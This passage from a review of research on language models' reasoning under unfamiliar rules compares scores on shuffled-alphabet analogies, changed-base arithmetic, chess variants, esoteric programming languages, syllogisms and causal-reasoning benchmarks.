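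GPT-4 passed Lewis and Mitchell's check on the next letter every time, yet it solved fewer than half of their simplest puzzles, which used steps of one. Since it could identify the next letter, counting seems unlikely to have caused its failures on these puzzles.

But a puzzle has two steps. Given that *xylk* becomes *xylw*, a model must first recognise that *w* comes directly after *k* in the shuffled alphabet. It must then replace the *r* in *tnjr* with the letter that follows it. Lewis and Mitchell's check covers only the second step, and doesn't test whether a model can work out how two given letters are related.

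Webb and colleagues tested something close to that first step by asking GPT-4 for the interval between two letters in the shuffled alphabet. The right answer was between −2 and 2, and GPT-4 gave it 10.8% of the time. Someone who knew the range and picked one of its five whole numbers at random would be right 20% of the time. Lewis and Mitchell used an earlier version of GPT-4, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but together they suggest that GPT-4 could find a letter's neighbour but usually got the distance between two letters wrong.

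This would make sense given how the models learn. To find the next letter, a model can locate the given letter in the prompt and copy the letter after it, which is close to ordinary text prediction. The model has no such shortcut for measuring the distance between two letters.

Later research supports the idea that these are separate skills. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists and had them answer without any reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, counted the items in a list almost perfectly. With lists of 20 letters, it correctly named the letter at a given position 84% of the time when counting from the start, but only 16% when counting from the end. It correctly gave the position of one letter relative to another about 15% of the time.

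Much stronger models also made mistakes of this kind. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning switched off, misidentified the second-to-last letter of a four-letter list 27% of the time. Reasoning helped some models a great deal, but not the smallest ones. Another of Alibaba's models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, improved from 63% to 94% across four position tasks when it could write up to 256 tokens of working.

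Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that "counting" is too broad a name for GPT-4's difficulty. Some models do miscount, though. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models counted the items in lists of 3 to 15. In one comparison, the older Qwen 2.5-32B was right about every list of ten items but only 5% of lists of eleven. It often gave a nearby even number when the true count was odd, although the researchers could usually recover the correct count from its internal activity. These results come from other models, so they can't explain why GPT-4 failed the letter puzzles. But they do show that a model can count well and still have trouble with positions, and that a model can miscount for reasons that have little to do with the length of the list.

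The dispute is then about whether recognising the distance between two letters is an auxiliary demand. Webb and colleagues say that code helped GPT-4 only to produce "the inputs to analogical reasoning". Their view is plausible for steps of two, where the solver has to move along the list twice and remember the letter in between. Steps of two were harder for the models that Stevenson and colleagues tested and for the people in Webb and colleagues' study. Hodel and West combined a shuffled alphabet with steps of two, so GPT-3's low scores in their study may be partly due to this extra work.

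The counting explanation is much less plausible for steps of one. A successor puzzle tests whether the solver notices that one letter has changed into the next. A model that can't do this in a new alphabet has missed the relation on which the analogy depends, and it seems odd to say that its ability to reason by analogy is intact. The counting explanation is therefore a stronger objection to Hodel and West's experiment than to Lewis and Mitchell's.

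The length of the alphabet is also evidence against the counting explanation. Lewis and Mitchell's simplest symbol puzzles used alphabets of only ten symbols, which should be easier to count through than 26 letters. Yet the models did worse on them than on the shuffled-letter puzzles. This is only suggestive, because the letter puzzles, unlike the symbol puzzles, included some types that depend less on the order of the alphabet.

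Stevenson and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Their models could usually name the letter before a given one but had trouble with analogies that required this step. The hardest of their five puzzles required replacing a letter with the one before it in a string where every letter was doubled. Averaged over the three alphabets, Claude 3.5 solved it 20% of the time and the easiest puzzle 90% of the time. But the children's scores also dropped, from 85% to 38%, so the puzzle was clearly difficult for reasons that aren't specific to language models. The follow-up test provides better evidence because it used one rule at a time, and the models still struggled to apply the predecessor rule to symbols. Even that doesn't fully separate the two explanations, since the model had to recognise the rule from an example before applying it.

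### GPT-5.4 and four other models

In November 2026 Long and colleagues ran the puzzles from Webb and colleagues' study on five newer models. Each model, at each setting, answered 1,200 puzzles, 100 of every type with steps of one and 100 with steps of two. GPT-5.4 ran at high reasoning effort and the others at their default settings:

| | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
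| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu AI) | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Long and colleagues did not test people, but for comparison they cite Webb and colleagues' study, whose participants solved 51.5% of the two-step puzzles. Four of the models beat that score, and GLM-5.3 fell well short of it. But 51.5% is a low standard, because those participants had at most ten minutes for the whole experiment and because Hodel and West's students had done about as well on shuffled two-step puzzles as on ordinary ones.

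With the larger step, accuracy fell by about 29 percentage points for GLM-5.3 but by about 5 or less for each of the other models. If difficulty with distances caused most of the errors, we might expect larger drops for the other models too. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, got more than a third of the one-step puzzles wrong but did only slightly worse with steps of two.

Many of the remaining errors were on puzzles that required fixing a sequence. With steps of two, Kimi-K3 solved 48% of these puzzles, GLM-5.3 solved 7% and Qwen3.8-27B solved 3%. More than half of Kimi-K3's errors with steps of two were on this type. GPT-4 with code had never given the expected answer to these puzzles, but all its answers to the ten with steps of two had followed a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues accepted only the expected answer and did not classify the others, so some of these very low scores may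 count sensible answers as errors.

Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on one-step puzzles from 89.3% to 99.2%, while its average time per puzzle rose only from 9.1 to 11.4 seconds. Slower models were not always more accurate. GLM-5.3 took 63.8 seconds per one-step puzzle and had the lowest score. Computing budgets also differed between companies, so the ranking compares the models at particular settings, not at their best.

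Long and colleagues do not say whether any of the models could run code, which GPT-4 had needed to reach the human level. If GPT-5.4 had no tools, a model can now do in its own working what GPT-4 needed a program to do. If it did have tools, the result is mostly a more reliable version of the 2024 one. Even without tools, a reasoning model can number the letters in its chain of thought, so a high score doesn't show whether it solved the puzzles by comparing positions or by moving from neighbour to neighbour.

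The test also used a single shuffled alphabet, which has been public since 2023, so the newer models may have trained on it. Webb and colleagues made a second alphabet when they had this problem with GPT-4, but Long and colleagues used only the one. They also didn't give the models the same puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, so for most models we can't calculate the gap between ordinary and shuffled scores. For GPT-5.4, the gap can be at most 0.8 points with steps of one and 2.7 with steps of two, because its shuffled scores were already that close to 100%.

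In 2023, Hodel and West correctly concluded that GPT-3 could not handle most types of shuffled two-step puzzle, and that matching students on familiar puzzles was not enough to establish a general ability. Webb and colleagues had claimed such an ability for GPT-3. Their later argument about counting does not justify that claim, because GPT-3 could not reliably apply what it knew about analogies to a new order. Hodel and West also thought that GPT-3 did well only on puzzles that resembled its training data. This is no longer a good description of the best language models, unless GPT-5.4 got its score because it had seen this particular alphabet. Repeating the test with a newly shuffled alphabet would be an easy way to find out.

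## Familiar tasks under changed rules

Researchers can change many rules besides the order of the alphabet. Wu and colleagues made variants of eleven tasks, from addition to a card game, and tested four models from early 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2. The models did worse on most of the variants, often by a wide margin. More recent experiments have used unfamiliar chess positions and obscure programming languages. On the programming problems, a model that otherwise fails almost completely can score nearly 100% when it has a place to write and test its code.

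### GPT-4's scores on the eleven tasks

GPT-4 was the strongest of the four models, and its results are the easiest to interpret because it usually passed the comprehension checks. The table gives its scores with prompts that asked it to think step by step, except for writing programs, where the prompt did not include this request. Scores for tasks with several variants are averages.

| Task | Change | Default | Variant | Check |
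|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 to bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 | 98.2% | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Predict a program's output | Count positions from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Write a program | Count positions from 1, not 0 | 82.5% | 40.5% | – |
| Find a sentence's subject and verb | English word order to five others | 76.0% | 68.6% | 97.0% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | True premises to false ones | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
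| Place objects in a room | Swap, rotate or shuffle the compass directions | 98.0% | 25.5% | 100% |
| Draw an object using code | Turn it sideways or upside down | 86.0% | 50.0% | 91.0% |
| Finger a guitar chord | Standard tuning to five others | 42.5% | 17.3% | 100% |
| Name a note in a famous tune | C major to 20 other keys | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Swap the knights and bishops | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
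| Complete a trio in the card game SET | Invert the rule for one feature | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

The largest gap is in the room task. The prompt might put the fridge on the west side, define each compass direction by coordinates, and ask where everything goes. GPT-4 had to restate the directions in its answer and always did so correctly. But when the directions were turned by 180 degrees, it placed all three objects correctly in only 9% of rooms, while guessing would give about 17%. A score below chance suggests that it often copied out the new directions and then used the old ones.

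### Sums, programs, chess and guitars

In base 9, 58 plus 47 is 116, instead of 105 as in base 10. In the right-hand column, 8 plus 7 is fifteen, which is one nine and six, so the last digit is 6, with 1 to carry. In the next column, 5 plus 4 plus the carried 1 is ten, which is one nine and one, so the first two digits are 11.

Wu and colleagues tested 1,000 sums in each base. For the unusual bases, they kept only sums whose answers differ from the base-10 ones, so a model that ignored the instruction would score zero. GPT-4 scored as follows:

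| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Check (name the next number) | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

This way of choosing sums made the variants slightly harder, because every sum in bases 8 and 9 involved a carry, while some of the base-10 sums did not. But carrying can't have been very difficult for GPT-4, since it got all 1,000 base-10 sums right with the plain prompt.

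The two programming tasks use ThonPy, an invented version of Python that counts positions from 1 instead of 0. One sample program adds up the even numbers at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on. Given the list 4, 88, it returns 88 in Python, where 88 is at position 1. In ThonPy, 4 is at position 1, so the program returns 4. GPT-4 predicted about three quarters of such outputs correctly in Python and about one quarter in ThonPy.

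GPT-4 answered 91% of the simple ThonPy checks correctly, but a program may look up list items many times. A model with an independent 9% chance of error on each lookup would get ten lookups right only 39% of the time. Occasional use of Python's numbering could therefore explain much of the drop, even if GPT-4 was able to apply the new rule.

GPT-4 wrote programs less accurately in ThonPy, a version of Python that numbers list elements from 1 instead of 0. On all 164 HumanEval exercises, its score fell from 87.4% in Python to 68.2% in ThonPy. On the 53 exercises where the numbering affects whether the standard solution works, it fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. The drop is smaller on the full set because a model can ignore the new rule and still pass the other exercises.

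In the chess task, the model had to say whether the first four moves of a game, two by each player, were legal. Normally, once White has advanced the king's pawn, the bishop beside the king can move to the square that the pawn left. In the variant, the knights and bishops swap starting places, so the piece beside the king is a knight, which can't reach that square in one move. Half of the 400 openings were legal only in normal chess and half only in the variant, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 scored 87.8% in normal chess but 53.6% in the variant, even though it could always name the new starting squares.

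Similarly, the fingering for a guitar chord depends on the tuning. Each fret raises a string's note by a semitone. In standard tuning, a player can make an E minor chord by pressing the A and D strings at the second fret and leaving the other four open. In drop-D, a popular alternative, the lowest string is tuned to D, two semitones below its usual E, so the player must press that string at the second fret as well. GPT-4 gave a correct fingering for 42.5% of 120 chords in standard tuning, 25.8% in drop-D and 10.0% with two strings retuned. It correctly named the notes on the strings in every tuning.

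### Common variants and rare ones

If models rely on what they have seen often, they should do better on common variants of a task than on rare ones. Number bases are a good test because programmers often use bases 8 and 16, while the rarer bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10. All four models generally did better in bases 8 and 16, so familiarity evidently mattered more than closeness to base 10. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 82% in base 8 and 63% in base 16, but only 23% in base 9 and 38% in base 11.

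Wu and colleagues also point out that drop-D was GPT-4's best alternative guitar tuning. This is weaker evidence, because with the step-by-step prompt GPT-4 solved 31 chords in drop-D and 29 in a rare tuning that raises the second-lowest string from A to B. Closeness to standard tuning explains the guitar results somewhat better, since GPT-4 did worst when two strings changed.

The easiest variant of the room task swapped north and south. GPT-4 scored 71% on it and no more than 24% on any other variant. In the default, north pointed towards smaller vertical coordinates, as in most image software, which counts from the top of the screen. Swapping north and south gives the convention of ordinary graphs, which many plotting programs use. PaLM-2 scored higher with the swap (95%) than with the default (84%). Researchers have to guess which condition is most common in the training data, and here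 they may have guessed wrong for PaLM-2.

Another sign of recall is that asking GPT-4 to think step by step lowered its score on ordinary ukulele chords from 39.8% to 20.4%, but raised its average on four unusual tunings from 1.9% to 10.2%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may have memorised the usual answers without knowing how to derive them, so it makes mistakes when it has to spell out the steps. They also say the prompt may lead a model to overthink easy questions, but that would not explain why it helped with the unusual tunings.

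### Why reasoning and reciting can go together

GPT-4 got more than a third of base-9 sums right, while a model that could only recite would get almost none. Wu and colleagues therefore describe a continuum between reasoning and reciting rather than a strict choice. Someone adding 8 and 7 in base 9 may do both, recalling from base 10 that they make fifteen and then working out that fifteen is one nine and six.

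They also found that default and variant scores tend to rise and fall together. In the card game SET, a valid set is three cards that are all alike or all different in each of four features. When GPT-4 had to find one missing card, it scored 100% under the normal rules and 61% under the changed ones. When it had to find two, it scored 24% and 6%. Models that did better on a default task also usually did better on its variants. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence of some transferable skill and a reason not to dismiss ordinary tests. But part of the correlation may reflect difficulty, because finding two cards is harder than finding one under either set of rules.

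The gap in accuracy between base 10 and bases 11 and 16 widens as the sums get longer. When the numbers went from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 83% in base 10, but from 57% to 9% in base 11 and from 74% to 9% in base 16. Wu and colleagues attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorisation, since a memorised answer need not get harder to produce as the numbers get longer. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised most of these sums. It more likely learned a method for adding in base 10 that it could not easily adapt to other bases.

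GPT-4 added much more accurately in unfamiliar bases when the prompt included worked examples. Wu and colleagues gave it up to 16, each showing the column-by-column working. In base 8, one example raised accuracy from 60% to 97%, and 16 closed the gap with base 10. In base 9, accuracy rose from 39% to 88%. Accuracy in bases 11 and 16 fell with a single example, perhaps because these bases use letters as digits, but reached 87% and 89% with more. Sixteen examples are hardly enough to teach a model to add from scratch. They probably showed GPT-4 how to apply something it had already learned, which would mean that its original scores understated its ability.

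Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps they measured could be too large or too small. Naming a note in an unusual key may take an extra step, because a model, like many musicians, might recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it. The gap would then partly reflect this extra work. But needing to start from the usual key may itself be a sign of dependence on it.

The gaps could also be too small, because some variants may be fairly common online. For instance, the training data may include code for drawing upside-down versions of the same objects. Other variants allow shortcuts. If a logic problem about dogs becomes one about headphones, a model can change the word back and solve the familiar version. This shortcut doesn't fully work for ThonPy. Subtracting 1 from every position would break Python's dictionaries, which look items up by label and which ThonPy leaves unchanged.

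### Reasoning models and unusual rules

Reasoning models can spend much longer on such problems. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reuses the addition prompt from 2023, and its sample answers include the sum 66 + 50 in base 7. The model adds 6 and 5 in base 10 to get 11, divides by 7, writes the remainder 4 and carries 1 to get the correct answer, 146. It also converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and confirms that 83 is 146 in base 7. Like GPT-4 with code on the letter puzzles, the model gets the right answer by turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. A high score in base 7 would therefore show that a model can convert reliably, but the model could still depend heavily on base 10.

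Reinforcement learning does not guarantee this flexibility. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, on problems whose stated rules contradict established facts. The larger model scored 41.2% on these problems, compared with 74.8% on an ordinary test set, and the smaller one scored 36.0%, compared with 64.2%. The paper attributes the drop to models reciting what they had memorised, partly because the chain of thought showed a model doing this. Both models were small even for 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

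### Chess positions from familiar to random

The chess experiment by Pleiss and colleagues, with its common openings, positions after random moves and pieces on random squares, also covered three generations of OpenAI models. These are the percentages of illegal moves when the models named the starting and ending squares:

| | Common openings | After random moves | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
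| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

With little reasoning, GPT-5 was hardly better than GPT-4o on the random squares. Moderate reasoning improved results on them far more than switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 did.

Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless think that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because each extra token helped less in unfamiliar positions. Their results don't support this very well. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning played no illegal moves in 500 positions reached by random moves, which it had almost certainly never seen. Reasoning also reduced the average damage from its moves by 85% in these positions, compared with 77% in common openings. If reasoning mostly helped the model retrieve familiar positions, we would expect the larger reduction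 in the openings.

Placing the pieces randomly also left the player to move in check in 54% of positions, compared with 3.4% after random moves and 0.4% in the openings. A player in check must deal with the threat to the king, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of the randomly placed positions with a check and 0.9% of those without one, so its remaining difficulty was almost entirely with noticing or answering checks.

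This weakens the evidence from illegal moves. The rules are the same in every position, but the random positions require the rule about check far more often. To apply it, a model has to search a text description of the board for attackers, so the task is harder as well as less familiar. Unfamiliarity still has an effect, though. In positions without a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 33% when the positions came from random moves to 52% when the pieces were on random squares.

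Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 72% illegal moves on random squares also needs a correction, because it includes answers cut off at the 1,024-token limit. This happened in 40% of these positions, when Claude began explaining its reasoning despite instructions not to. Without the cut-off answers, the rate is 54%. The excluded positions may have been harder than average, so the rate without a token limit could differ from both figures.

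### Programming in rare languages

Programmers have invented hundreds of "esoteric" languages as jokes or puzzles, and almost nobody uses them for real work. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) used five of them to test whether models can program in a language they have rarely seen. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells, change the numbers in them by one, repeat steps, and read or print characters. Befunge-98 programs run in different directions across a grid. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs look like plays, and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions.

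Sharma and Chopra estimated how rare the languages are in training data by counting projects with the relevant label on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Python had 684,596 projects. Brainfuck had 2,028, Whitespace 125, Befunge-98 86, Unlambda 25 and Shakespeare 11. They then gave models 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. The best models solved all 80 in Python. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with the language's documentation in the prompt and five attempts with feedback from running the code. Every problem solved in these languages was in the easiest quarter.

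In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote valid code, but the programs often did the wrong thing. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its programs failed before running. Three solved examples in the prompt raised the models' average by only 0.8 percentage points. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with an earlier study, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. Pyth is a relative of Python, so the models could use what they had learned from Python.

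Unfamiliarity can't account for the whole 89-point gap between Python and the best result in an esoteric language. The inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, and a task that takes one line of Python may need thousands of characters of Brainfuck. Human programmers would also find them much harder than Python, but Sharma and Chopra did not test any programmers.

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. They left out Unlambda because it ran too slowly. The agents could test their code as often as they liked and submit up to three solutions to each problem. GPT-5.4, which had solved at most 6% of the Brainfuck problems and none in Whitespace, now solved 99% and 100%. These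 were the scores:

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% |

The two best agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it by hand. The prompt had not suggested this technique, which is called metaprogramming. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 characters by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. The Python program could keep track of which number was in which memory cell, which is hard to do when writing Brainfuck directly.

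When Sharma and colleagues banned metaprogramming, in which the model writes a program that generates the Brainfuck code, Opus went from solving 64 of the 80 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The technique worked about as well for GPT-5.4 in JavaScript or Rust as in Python, so the agents needed some familiar language to work from. To write a program that produces correct Brainfuck, the model still has to know exactly what each command does and how to build larger operations from these commands. This is true even if the technique makes the problem familiar again, as in the letter puzzles. An experienced programmer would probably solve the problems in the same way.

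Even under the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the Brainfuck problems, about six times its best score without the agent's tools. Sharma and colleagues found that the ban made little difference to either agent in Whitespace or Shakespeare. GPT-5.4 solved every Whitespace problem, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation in *EsoLang-Bench* that models failed in Whitespace because it is so rare in their training data. The language was just as rare in the second study, but the model could now keep files, try out small pieces of code and correct them.

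The weaker agents had these advantages too, but several of them still solved very little outside Whitespace. Written advice to use metaprogramming barely helped them. A small library of Python code for generating Brainfuck, with no solutions to the problems, raised the number solved from 12 to 64 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 5 to 53 for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 4 to 7 for Haiku 4.5. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use metaprogramming once they had the basic parts, but could not build those parts themselves.

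## Changed facts and changed causes

Researchers can also keep a task's symbols and rules but change what is true or what causes what. For example, they might give a model a table that lists the wrong nationality for a footballer. This creates a new difficulty, because a model that knows the real facts may be unable to reason from the changed ones, or it may fail to ignore the real ones.

### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

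An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It doesn't matter whether the conclusion is true in reality. Here is one argument in three versions:

| Version | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | All students read | Some readers write essays | Some students write essays |
| Unbelievable | All students read | Some readers are professors | Some students are professors |
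| Nonsense | All glorps are zimons | Some zimons are blargs | Some glorps are blargs |

All three have the same form, which is invalid because the readers who write essays might not include any students. Yet people often accept the first version and are much less likely to accept the second. Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that the subject matter of a problem influences judgements about its logic.

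For *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new problems of this kind and gave them to several hundred people and five models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Both people and models judged arguments more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. Their main mistake was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. GPT-4 was less accurate with false premises in Wu and colleagues' logic task, which fits this pattern.

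An easier task produced hardly any content effect. People and models had to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then", and both usually gave the logical answer, that seas are smaller than puddles. They could evidently reason from a false premise when the reasoning took only one step.

By 2025 the best models showed very little of this bias. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models 160 arguments, half of them with nonsense words. They compared accuracy on arguments where believability and logic agree with accuracy on arguments where the two conflict. The difference was under 2 percentage points for the four most accurate models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was largest for Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 82.0% on the first group and 35.2% on the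 second.

Llama's result is poor evidence of a content effect, though. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, and their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the first group were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the second. A model that called every argument invalid would therefore score 78% and 26% on the two groups. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. This tendency alone would produce a difference of about 43 points between them.

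Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, avoided this problem by measuring the effect separately for valid and invalid arguments and averaging the two. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it recognised every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61% of those with an implausible one. It rejected 98% of invalid arguments with implausible conclusions but only 68% of those with plausible ones. The average effect was 35 percentage points. It fell to 10 when the model wrote a chain of thought, and for Qwen3-14B it fell from 21 to 1.

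Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They took a model's average internal activity when it labelled arguments valid and subtracted the average when it labelled them invalid, then did the same for statements it labelled true and false. The two differences were similar, and adding the true-false difference to the model's activity could make it label an invalid argument valid. An adjustment that separated the two differences reduced the content effect and improved accuracy. Some of the errors therefore probably came from belief interfering with a judgement of validity the model could otherwise make.

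### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Suppose that 200 people have an illness, half of them mildly and half severely. Severity affects who takes a medicine, and both severity and the medicine affect who recovers. In a causal graph, we would draw arrows from severity to medicine, from severity to recovery and from medicine to recovery. The numbers are as follows:

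| | Recovered with medicine | Recovered without medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 20 of 20 (100%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Severely ill | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Everyone | 60 of 100 (60%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

Questions about association concern what we can expect when we observe something. For example, 60% of people who took the medicine recovered, compared with 78% of those who didn't, because most of the people who took it were severely ill.

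A question about intervention asks what would happen if we acted. If we gave everyone the medicine, severity would no longer affect who takes it. Half the people are mildly ill and half severely, so, writing "do" for an action, we get:

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{medicine})) = 0.5 \times 1.00 + 0.5 \times 0.50 = 0.75$$

If nobody took the medicine, the figure would be 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60. The medicine therefore helps, even though the people who took it did worse.

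A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a case whose outcome we already know. An example is whether a severely ill woman who took the medicine and recovered would have recovered without it. If the medicine never prevents a recovery, the 50% of severely ill people who recover with it include the 30% who would have recovered anyway. The chance that she would have recovered without it is therefore 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%. For a new severely ill patient who goes without the medicine, the chance of recovery is 30%. The woman's chance is higher because her recovery is evidence that she was one of the more resilient patients, and a correct answer has to use that evidence.

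### The same causes under different names

CLadder, a test that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, has 10,112 yes-or-no questions across the three levels. A program chooses a causal graph and a set of probabilities, writes them out in words and calculates the answer. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) gives an example in which talent and hard work both help students get into elite institutions. Among those admitted, talent and hard work have a correlation of −0.66. The correct answer to "Does talent affect how hard they work?" is still no. The correlation arises because students with less talent usually had to work harder to get in.

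The program can put different names on the same graph. The common-sense version uses familiar causes and effects. The anti-common-sense version replaces one of them with an unrelated item, so ear shape might affect tar in the lungs. The nonsense version uses invented words, as in "zory affects gwet". The calculation is the same each time, so a model that relies on facts about the world from its training data should do worse on the second and third versions.

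GPT-4 answered 70% of the questions correctly in 2023, and Jin and colleagues found that nonsense words made almost no difference. But in *Caliper* (2026), replacing the names with anonymous labels lowered the accuracy of five models by an average of 7.6 points on interventions and 2.7 on counterfactuals. Some of these models, though, were barely better than guessing to begin with. Mistral-7B, for example, had answered 56% of the counterfactual questions correctly, so its accuracy could not fall much.

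Recent reasoning models often score above 90% on CLadder, but Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that this is weak evidence of causal reasoning. They generated 9,866 new questions and found that the program used to generate them leaves clues to the answers. For example, in many questions about the effect of an action, comparing the first two probabilities gives the answer. A random forest, a simple statistical method that does no causal reasoning, scored 87% after training on surface features of the questions.

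Clarke and colleagues then deleted the background and the causal graph from the questions, which should have made many of them impossible to answer properly. Five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The researchers think the models most likely learned the clues from copies of CLadder in their training data. In support of this, four smaller models that had probably never seen the test started at 52% to 64% and all passed 80% after training on 2,000 of its questions.

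The deletions show that a high score on CLadder doesn't require using the graph. They are weaker evidence about what the models do when the graph is there, because a good reasoner with missing information would also make the most natural guess, which is usually right in CLadder. Clarke and colleagues add that models with high CLadder scores do no better than chance on CounterBench, a similar test. However, *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports CounterBench scores of 77% to 86% for six recent models. It is unclear why these results differ so much.

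### Working out a hidden cause

Many tests called "counterfactual" don't test reasoning at Pearl's third level. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, point out that addition in base 9 is an intervention, because the prompt states everything the model needs. They therefore wrote problems in which the model has to infer a hidden quantity from what happened.

In one problem, Ravi orders catering trays at $68 each, with 14% off the price of the trays and an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88 in total, and the task is to work out what eleven would have cost. The discounted price of six trays is $350.88, so the fees come to $3.00, or 50 cents per tray. Eleven trays would have cost $643.28 plus $5.50 in fees, which is $648.78. The intervention version is the same except that it states the fee.

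GPT-4o solved 93.1% of the problems that stated the hidden quantity and 68.6% of those that did not. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 95.1% to 82.2%. Vashishtha and colleagues also used short computer programs with one or more hidden numbers. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, was nearly perfect when given the hidden numbers. Without them, it gave exactly the right answers for 76% of simple programs and 42% of programs with three hidden numbers.

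Real-world knowledge can't explain these gaps, because nobody has prior beliefs about Ravi's service fee or a random number in a program. The models must have had trouble with the reasoning itself, though that trouble may have little to do with causes. Finding the fee is ordinary algebra, and working backwards from a program's output is usually harder than running the program. Several hidden values often fit the same output, so the model also had to list every possible answer. Vashishtha and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know how much harder people find the hidden versions.

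Training helped, but the improvement depended on the method. Vashishtha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on simple programs with "if" and "else" branches, either by having it imitate a stronger model's working or by reinforcement learning. These are the percentages of exactly right answers:

| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New programs of the same type | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
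| Three hidden numbers | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| "While" loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Training by imitation hardly helped the model with unfamiliar types of program. Reinforcement learning carried over better, including to word problems like the one about Ravi, but the model still failed on more than 90% of the programs with "while" loops.

### Open-ended questions

Questions such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" have no single right answer. Wang, Du and colleagues collected 220 of them for a test called WhatIfBench, from sources such as the website *xkcd What If* and forums about alternative history. GPT-5.4 marks each answer in two ways. It breaks the answer into causal links and checks whether the text supports each one, and it scores the answer against a list of points specific to the question. The final score is the average of the two scores.

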